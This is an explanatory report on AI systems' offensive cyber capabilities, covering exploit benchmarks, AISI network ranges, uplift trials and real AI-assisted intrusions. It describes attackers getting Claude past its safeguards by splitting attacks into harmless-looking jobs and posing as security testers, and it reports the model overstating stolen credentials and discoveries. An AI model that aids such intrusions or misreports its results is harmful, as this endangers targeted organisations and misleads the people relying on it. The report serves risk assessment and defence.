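In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 might still be able to exploit a small share of such flaws, since a model that could exploit 7% of them would have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 41. But the result rules out a success rate near that of the best closed models under these conditions.

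The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives overall scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. The score evidently also gives credit for the lower steps of the ladder, so a model can get 32% without completing a single exploit. The rise from 24% to 32% therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models had come any closer to taking over a browser in practice.

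UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so members of the public would have found those models less helpful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, so an attacker could have used it more easily than the American models, though it was weaker.

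The comparison was out of date within weeks, at least for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress among them.

### Flaws in real software

Benchmarks built from known flaws can't show whether AI finds new ones in software that people depend on. An early sign that it does came from XBOW, a company that builds an AI system for finding security holes. According to Irregular, XBOW reported in 2025 that its system had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. This is better evidence of high output than of unusual skill, because the ranking adds up many reports, and a system that runs continuously can reach the top without finding anything that the best human researchers would have missed.

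A more consequential case came on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, the programming language used by WordPress and much of the rest of the web, released fixes for two flaws. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The security company Wiz said that at least one of them affected every version of PHP from the previous ten years.

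Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But people had already identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and the Guardian. In early August 2026, researchers at a firm called Calif turned these weaknesses into working exploits by combining their own expertise with advanced AI tools provided through an OpenAI programme. OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, said the bug had gone unfixed because no human attacker could use it.

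If this account is right, the hardest part of the PHP case was turning a known weakness into an exploit, the same step that separated the models in ExploitBench. It also means that a defender's judgement that a real flaw is too difficult to exploit can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. The records of old software projects probably contain many such judgements, and nobody knows how many of the flaws a current model could exploit.

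The case is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Calif's researchers were experts, one of them warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and nobody ran a comparison team without AI. Published accounts also differ on who deserves credit. OpenAI said that a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol had identified one of the flaws and that Wiz had found both, while WIRED put Calif first. Successes like this get far more attention than searches that find nothing or false alarms that maintainers have to check and reject.

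OpenAI's claim to have been ahead of the attackers is plausible but can't be fully verified. Calif had its exploits in early August, and the internet company Cloudflare reported thousands of attempted attacks only in the ten hours before the announcement. But an attacker who used the flaws sparingly before then might have gone unnoticed.

### What an isolated task leaves out

All the tests of hacking skill in this section begin by telling the model what to attack. A capture-the-flag task always contains a flag, and ExploitBench even shows the model the flaw. Tarnbrook's attackers can't be sure that any given target has a weakness they can use. They have to decide whether to spend the week on the document reader, the company's website or the five engineers, and when to give up on one and try another. They also have to decide whether Tarnbrook is worth attacking at all. A model that is excellent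 at solving problems chosen for it could still waste most of its effort on attacks that had little chance of working.

In a real attack, a model also has to link successful steps together. Irregular found in late 2025 that models usually got individual commands right but were much worse at strategy. They lost track of the network's layout and what they had already tried, and often couldn't find an alternative when their route was blocked. Models have improved a great deal since then. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, though its designers had not planted a route for them to find.

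Avoiding detection remains the least tested of these abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that the model could perform some tasks requiring knowledge that most human experts lack, but that weak operational security (the practice of avoiding detection) still limited its use in real attacks. The newer models' success doesn't show whether they have overcome this weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) pointed out that Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines but had no security team to respond to an alarm. In an ordinary capture-the-flag task, a model gets the same mark whether it takes the flag quietly on the first try or after hundreds of noisy failures. At Tarnbrook, the first few failures might get the engineer's laptop disconnected.

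## How far can an AI agent get once it is inside a network?

Suppose nobody disconnects the laptop, so the attackers keep their foothold at Tarnbrook. They give the rest of the job to an AI agent, which has to find its own way from the laptop to the design office. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used AI for lateral movement, so most of the evidence comes from cyber ranges. AISI has published results for three of these ranges.

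### A 32-step attack and a 7-step attack

The first range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI planted the weaknesses, so a route to full takeover exists. The second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, the kind of operational technology that runs Tarnbrook's factory line.

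In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single attempt, with a larger token budget, completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three.

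The best attempt at The Last Ones covered 22 of its 32 steps, or 69%, but only about 43% of the work, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated that an expert would take about six hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for all 32. The remaining ten steps would therefore take an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22.

In April 2026, AISI raised its estimate of how long the attack would take a human from 14 hours to 20, and it has used that figure since. AISI gave no reason for the change in its April post, which refers readers to the earlier paper for a description of the range. The number of steps is still 32, so AISI probably revised its view of how long the same attack takes, but that is a guess. The gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of how rough they are, and a claim that an AI "completed a 20-hour attack" is just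 as rough.

### What ten times the tokens buys

When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the models got up to 59% further. Opus 4.6 probably gained the most, because a 59% gain would raise its average from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and AISI later reported that it averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens.

AISI found that progress was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in the number of tokens added roughly the same number of steps on average. For Opus 4.6, that was about six steps. It averaged almost ten steps with the first 10 million tokens and six more with the next 90 million. Each extra step took more tokens than the one before, although AISI saw no point at which more tokens stopped helping.

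An attacker needs no skill and little money to get these gains. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

But Opus 4.6 would have needed a far larger budget to finish The Last Ones. Its average attempt ended 16 steps short. At six more steps for every tenfold increase in budget, closing that gap would take around 400 times the budget, or more than $30,000 per attempt. This estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the budgets AISI tested, and it may not, because the late steps take people much longer. Two months later, a better model finished the range within the same limit of 100 million tokens.

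It is often unclear why a model stops where it does. AISI pointed out that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters a lot to an attacker, because a person checking in every few hours could fix a muddled plan, but someone without expertise couldn't supply a missing exploit.

### The first complete attacks

In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came mainly from the three attempts that got through the difficult late steps.

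It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's office systems, so we learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An attacker who wanted to stop Tarnbrook's factory could get stuck there too, because the route to the machines often passes through the office network.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

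Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times out of ten, so the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. AISI also noted that the improvement came without a new model release. Testing a model only at release could miss a change like this.

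UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones range by July. The best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range once in ten attempts, so completing it no longer required a closed model.

AISI cautiously concluded from Mythos Preview's first success that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. The model faced no penalty on the range for setting off alarms. That matters because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

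*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found less impressive results. It tested models on several openly available ranges with realistic web applications and internal networks. The models exploited real web flaws, made some progress through the networks and altered their malicious code to get past protections on individual machines. But they overlooked less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after the break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. They also left warning signs when the range had defences.

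The unevenness matches AISI's results. The Last Ones may partly hide agents' weakness at spotting less obvious ways in, because its designers laid out the steps in order and made sure that each could lead to the next. On a real network, an agent might spend a week searching a place that contains nothing useful.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its third range, Zero Energy, to remove that advantage. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and deliberately planted no route to the goal.

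According to Help Net Security, the company's Windows computers are divided among three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off ordinary laptops. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic to prevent tampering, and protection software runs on the individual machines.

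The agent's goal was to take control of the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's main administrator. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password. At Tarnbrook, controlling this domain would be like having the master key to the design office. AISI told the agent the goal but gave it no hints and no login details for the company's systems.

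The NCSC helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relied on another site's summary for this detail, the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. A team of skilled attackers might well have found one if they had spent days attacking the running network instead of reviewing its design.

AISI had not expected any public model to complete the range in 2026. On 1 December it reported that two had:

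| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Opus 4.6 got only halfway through The Last Ones, an easy network, with the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected network, and its median run used 73.1 million.

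With no prepared sequence of weaknesses to follow, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved and tested them with experiments. They combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones failed. Help Net Security reported that this work drew on cryptography and the internals of Windows and its network protocols, and that AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

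The Zero Energy attack gives some support to OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models Critical. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* also makes this point. OpenAI's published evidence for that rating was weakest on the second condition, which concerns new strategies for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy was a hardened target, the models had only a goal, and their methods seem to have been at least partly new. But the attack was hardly end-to-end, because the models could already reach the company's internal systems when it began.

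### Twenty-three successes on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. A model that succeeded only three-quarters of the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

But all 23 successful runs attacked the same network. A model that can find a weakness there once will probably find the same weakness, or a similar one, next time, so we can't treat the Astra models' successes as break-ins at 23 different companies. Gradual progress can also look sudden when an attack depends on a single step. A model just short of the skill for that step will fail every time, while a slightly better one may succeed every time.

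Irregular's results suggest that something like this happened. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company tested two models on a range of scenarios that required them to plan an attack, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%. This is a big improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to a perfect record.

### What made Zero Energy easier

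The most serious problem with the test was a badly configured router. The models were supposed to take over some outward-facing machines first and then use them to reach the protected systems, but the router let them reach those systems directly from their starting machine. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

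This matters less than it might seem for judging what an agent can do once it is inside a network, because AISI's earlier ranges also began after the break-in. But although AISI hadn't planted a route, it had accidentally shortened one, which made the range easier. Tarnbrook might have separated its design office so well that the engineer's laptop couldn't contact the servers there, and the agent would then have had to take over other machines on the way.

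We don't know whether the Astra models would have succeeded without the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and failed anyway, so the shortcut alone wasn't enough. The situation is also fairly realistic, because real companies make similar errors and AISI's own checks missed this one. In its next version, AISI plans to strengthen the separation and test models from one starting point outside the network and one inside.

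AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections that didn't work well on the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps passwords and hashes in memory that other programs can't read. It doesn't protect the central database where a domain keeps its administrator's hash, so it wouldn't have blocked the last step, but it could have made it harder for the models to steal other credentials along the way. The systems also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, according to Diario TI, so at least two months of updates were missing by then. Such a delay is careless for a company with valuable secrets, but it isn't unusual.

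No person or AI system was watching for alarms either. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, and in that time no defender changed a password or disconnected a server.

Zero Energy was a small network with no cloud services. Most companies now use a cloud provider to manage logins and much else, and an attacker would have to deal with those services as well. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the forgotten servers and old software that accumulate in a business over the years. Attackers often get in through these, so in this respect it was harder to attack than many real networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many that companies run.

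The goal was also narrow. An attacker who controls Tarnbrook's design office can probably read every file in it, but still has to work out which drawings are valuable and get them out. AISI didn't test whether the models could do either, or whether they could do lasting damage.

As in the comparison with Kimi K3, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the released versions should be much more likely to refuse to attack a network.

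The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. Help Net Security reported that, according to AISI, better supporting software, a bigger budget or guidance from a person could each have improved the results. AISI therefore regards its findings as a minimum.

Haigh said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks without human help. Both statements fit the evidence, but the test covered only one simulated network, so the second relies more on the NCSC's knowledge of how British companies protect themselves.

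### Booz Allen's ranking

Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cyber services, also tested 18 American and Chinese models for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It gave each model control of an attacking computer and had it attack a realistic company network. The model typed its own commands, with no special software to help it. In some runs it had an employee's stolen login, and in others it had to break in from outside with no prior access.

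The firm divided the attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the whole domain. It used network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors to check how far each model had got, so a model couldn't earn credit by claiming a success it hadn't achieved. This is how many models stopped at each stage:

| Furthest stage reached | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Control of the domain | 4 |
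| Lateral movement | 4 |
| Stealing credentials | 2 |
| Stable foothold | 1 |
| Initial access | 6 |
| None of these | 1 |

Booz Allen nevertheless concluded that only one model, Claude Mythos, could carry out the full attack. The other three models in the top row also took control at least once, but Claude Mythos did so in every attempt with the stolen login and was the only one to succeed from outside. Whether to count one model or four as capable depends on how much reliability an attacker needs. A criminal who can try hundreds of companies may accept a model that usually fails.

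The index covered 30 models when Booz Allen (2026) updated it on 28 October, and the firm placed three in its top category. Claude Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, with and without the stolen login.

The numerical scores are harder to interpret. The highest score for carrying out an attack was still 86 in October, although Opus 5 had by then succeeded every time, so the score must depend on something besides how far a model gets. According to the August report, models of all kinds were also almost perfect at finding a planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models in its table scored zero for finding vulnerabilities.

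Booz Allen's ranking also differs from AISI's in places. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 scored higher in Booz Allen's attack test and took control of the domain at least once. Both rankings may be right, since a model may happen to be good at the particular steps one network requires, but it would be unwise to rely on small differences in either.

Refusals may explain some of the low scores. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved staying hidden, while a version built for cyber work carried it out. In October, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack at all. AISI avoids this problem by testing models with their safeguards off.

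Supporting software made a large difference. Booz Allen reported that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos when connected to an attack harness, which is software that gives a model tools, a memory and feedback on its actions. Without a harness, Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than initial access. If the comparison is sound, anyone who ranks models tested without a harness could badly underestimate what a competent attacker can do with a cheaper model.

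Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings, because its report urges the United States to speed up its use of AI for both attack and defence, which is work the firm could be paid to do. But its results agree with AISI's on the main point, that the best models can now take over a simulated company network without help. The firm calls its network "defended", but it awarded points for how far a model got, whether or not the sensors had noticed it.

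Some practitioners think all such tests fall short. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-run attack testing, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that researchers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He said this in July, before Zero Energy, which answers part of his complaint. The defences still vary so much that the best result on each network supports a different conclusion:

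| Range | Defences | Best result | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route and nobody responding | 7 of 10 attempts, by July 2026 | An agent can take over a small, poorly protected company network once it has access |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with nobody responding | 3 of 10 attempts, by Mythos Preview in May 2026 | An agent can sometimes complete a simulated attack on industrial controls |
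| Zero Energy | Strong controls and automatic protection, but some Windows protections off and nobody responding | 12 of 12 runs, by GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | An agent that can already reach internal systems can find its own way through one well-protected network |
| Booz Allen's network | Intrusion sensors, with no points lost for detection | Full control in every attempt, by Claude Opus 5 in October 2026 | An agent can take over this network from outside as well as with a stolen login |

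## How much does AI help a human attacker?

The agents in those ranges worked alone, but many attackers do much of the hacking themselves and ask a model for help. A model's solo score is a poor guide to how much these attackers gain from it. A student who wants Tarnbrook's designs might get good advice from a chatbot but be unable to follow it. A more skilled attacker could follow it, but she would gain nothing from the model if she could have found the same advice with a search engine.

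### Why a trial needs a comparison group

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare how well people do with and without AI. Results over time are a poor substitute. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells training, reported in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* that two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. AI may well be the main reason for the increase, but the company warned that the number and mix of challenges had also changed.

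For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta compared how well the same people hacked with and without AI. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour hacking with a search engine, then an hour with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. They may have done better in the second hour because they had warmed up, or worse because they were tired. No group spent both hours without the model, so Meta could not separate these effects from the model's.

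A randomised controlled trial solves this problem. Researchers choose at random who gets AI, so the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated on average, and any large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

Some problems remain even then. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. People in the comparison group can secretly use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug. Models also change. One researcher preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests.

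Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it is to a determined attacker. The exception is that participants know whether they have AI, and those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to run the most direct test so far. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. About half were given AI and the rest worked without it. The researchers also divided participants by skill into novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. None represented expert attackers, because RAND wanted to study less skilled people.

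The participants with AI used leading 2025 models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had up to eight hours. The challenges formed three complete attack chains and covered network operations, taking over an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The easiest chain produced a visible difference:

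| Apparent effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Both figures in the first row compare people who had AI with people of similar skill who didn't. The 5 points are therefore the technical participants' gain from using AI, not the completion rate of novices without it.

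AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on, but no steady advantage at later steps. At Tarnbrook, such help might get the student as far as scanning the company's network but leave him unsure what to do with the results.

Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and about a fifth (roughly 16 people) had to follow up three or more times. RAND therefore measured how much AI helps people who have to work around its safeguards. Someone using an open-weight model might have had fewer requests refused, but the model would usually have been weaker.

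### "No effect found" is not "no effect"

Aguirre and colleagues described the gains in completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant, and the gains in speed were insignificant too. Chance could plausibly have produced differences of that size even if AI had no effect, but the results don't rule out an effect.

The distinction depends on the trial's statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without. Suppose also that 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it (these rates are invented). The 95% confidence interval for their gain would then run from about −3 to +39 percentage points, so AI might have slightly hindered them or more than doubled their chances of finishing.

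With those numbers, the trial would detect a true gain of 18 points only about 38% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group, nearly three times as many. The comparison between skill levels is even weaker. The novices gained 13 points more than the technical participants, but the margin of error on that difference would be around 30 points either way. RAND rightly described the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

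*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial from the same period, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76). The difference was also not statistically significant, but the result makes a gain as large as 18 points very unlikely, while RAND's result on the easiest chain is quite compatible with one.

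Almost everybody failed RAND's harder chains, so the trial also couldn't detect small improvements in people's chances on them. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, a group of 39 would most likely have no successes or one, with or without AI. But if thousands of people tried, three times as many would get in with AI. A null result on three chosen routes also can't rule out uplift on the others, as one of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out.

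Even a reliable null result goes out of date as models improve. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the biology participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better. The chatbots' weaknesses therefore explained part of what had looked like a limit on novices.

### From advice to action

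RAND's own result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

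The participants in the trial had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. A novice who asked how to get into a server would be given a command to type. If it produced an error, he had to notice which part of the error mattered, copy it back into the conversation and decide whether the next suggestion made sense. If he left out an important detail, the chatbot would give advice for the wrong situation. An agent runs the command itself, reads the entire error and tries again, so the novice has to supply little more than the goal and permission to continue.

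But RAND had switched to both an agent, Claude Code, and newer models, so the follow-up can't show how much each change contributed. A 2026 model used as a chatbot might have helped the participants a lot, and a 2025 model running as an agent might also have solved some of the challenges.

The second study also had no novices and no comparison group, so by itself it is a solo score, with all the weaknesses of one. It is more informative than most only because the first study had already shown how people did on the same challenges. Almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, so the uplift from an agent on those chains is roughly the share of people who can install and start it, multiplied by how often it succeeds. If 70% of novices could start the agent and it always solved the challenge, the uplift would be about 70 percentage points, far more than anything in the trial. The 70%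 is invented, because RAND didn't test how many novices could get Claude Code running. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledged that some would find it daunting, but pointed out that a chatbot could talk them through it.

The researchers running the agent also had advantages a novice would lack. They knew every challenge had a solution, and they could tell when a program had hung. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target, so the runs weren't all independent.

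More importantly, nobody was defending the targets, and a real attacker would still have to turn whatever they stole into money. RAND concluded that unskilled attackers may already be able to breach many systems that lack security updates. That seems reasonable, and a real case supports it. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an inexperienced man who gave his agents instructions as vague as "recon this". But neither the case nor the follow-up shows how often novices with agents fail.

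### Do novices or experts gain more?

Nobody appears to have published a newer randomised trial of people hacking with AI agents. The closest substitute is NeuroGrid, a three-day contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams working without agents each attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

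The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Much of the apparent extra benefit to weaker teams may come from casual entrants. Only 46% of the human teams finished even one challenge, compared with 73% of the AI teams, and some of the human teams that finished none may hardly have tried. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' rate was 1.70 times the human teams' rate among teams that had completed a challenge, almost the same as in the top 5%.

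The speed results suggest the opposite. Hack The Box reported that the best AI teams were 4.1 times as fast as the best human teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported weaker results for less-skilled teams. The average across all teams is unclear, because Hack The Box's briefing reports that the AI teams were 1.4 times faster and Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower. Teams that had built an agent before the contest were probably unusual, and the organiser sells training to companies worried about AI.

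People disagree partly because they count different things as a gain. Someone who already completes 90% of attacks can't improve by more than 10 percentage points, so a trial that counts completions will tend to show larger gains for beginners. An expert's gain would be in completing more attacks in the same time. If neither a beginner nor an expert can do a task but an agent can, as with RAND's harder chains, both may gain equally.

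Criminals' discussions suggest that beginners had gained little from AI until recently. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* summarises a study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who collected 97,895 threads from underground forums and read 3,203 of them closely. AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program, while less skilled people kept using ready-made scripts, which worked well enough. But the threads go back to late 2022, so many predate capable agents, and successful attackers have little reason to describe their methods in a forum.

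Anthropic, by contrast, concluded from the accounts it had banned that AI can now carry out work inside a network for people who lack the skill to do it themselves, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). Those accounts belonged to people who had already chosen to hack with AI, so they are a poor sample of criminals in general.

Beginners who rely on AI may also learn more slowly. CyLab Academy (2026) compared results from its student hacking competition from 2021 to 2026. New entrants were better prepared than in any earlier year, but students who returned after AI tools became common improved at nearly half the earlier rate. The data can't prove that AI was the cause. If it was, AI may produce many more people who can complete an easy attack without adding many who can rescue a difficult one when the agent gets stuck.

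Novices probably gain the most capability from AI, while experts probably gain the most throughput. The evidence about novices is fairly strong for undefended machines with known kinds of flaws, since people failed RAND's harder challenges and an agent then solved them with almost no help. It is much weaker for attacks on working companies, and RAND's trial is too small to show that novices gain more even on its easiest chain. The claim about experts rests mainly on one contest without random assignment. No published trial has compared experts who use current agents with equally good experts who don't, although experts with agents could probably do the most damage.

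## What have AI-run attacks on real networks achieved?

Without such a trial, the best evidence about attackers who use agents comes from their past attacks. Real networks have users, forgotten servers and sometimes active defenders, which the ranges lacked. But these attacks weren't controlled experiments, and we often learn about one only because an AI company checked its own logs or the attacker left a server exposed to the internet. Most of the people who describe the attacks also sell security products or AI.

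How far an attack got is also separate from how much people directed it. An attack can reach the data with a person approving every important step, and a fully autonomous one can achieve nothing.

### The spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The campaign later got the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts.

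Human operators chose the targets. They connected Claude Code to freely available hacking tools and wrote software that split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences.

Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to move between systems, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission.

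Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the number, pattern and speed of requests, which reached several operations per second at the peak. The figure therefore measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important each task was. For example, a person's decision about whether to break into a ministry would barely affect the figure if it took five minutes, even though it is the most important decision.

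An AI can run most of the commands in an attack while a human still directs it closely. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single hacker compromised nine Mexican government agencies, and Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to their computers. The hacker directed it throughout, writing 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands, or about one prompt for every five commands, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, which relays research by the security company Gambit.

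GTG-1002 succeeded against only "a handful" of its targets. Anthropic gave no number, but if it was five, the success rate was about 17%. The successful intrusions reached the last stage of the kill chain. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data and picked out proprietary information, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

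Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. At Tarnbrook, it might report stealing a secret pump design that is already in the company's brochure. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking also reduces the time an attacker saves, because it can take as long as doing the work.

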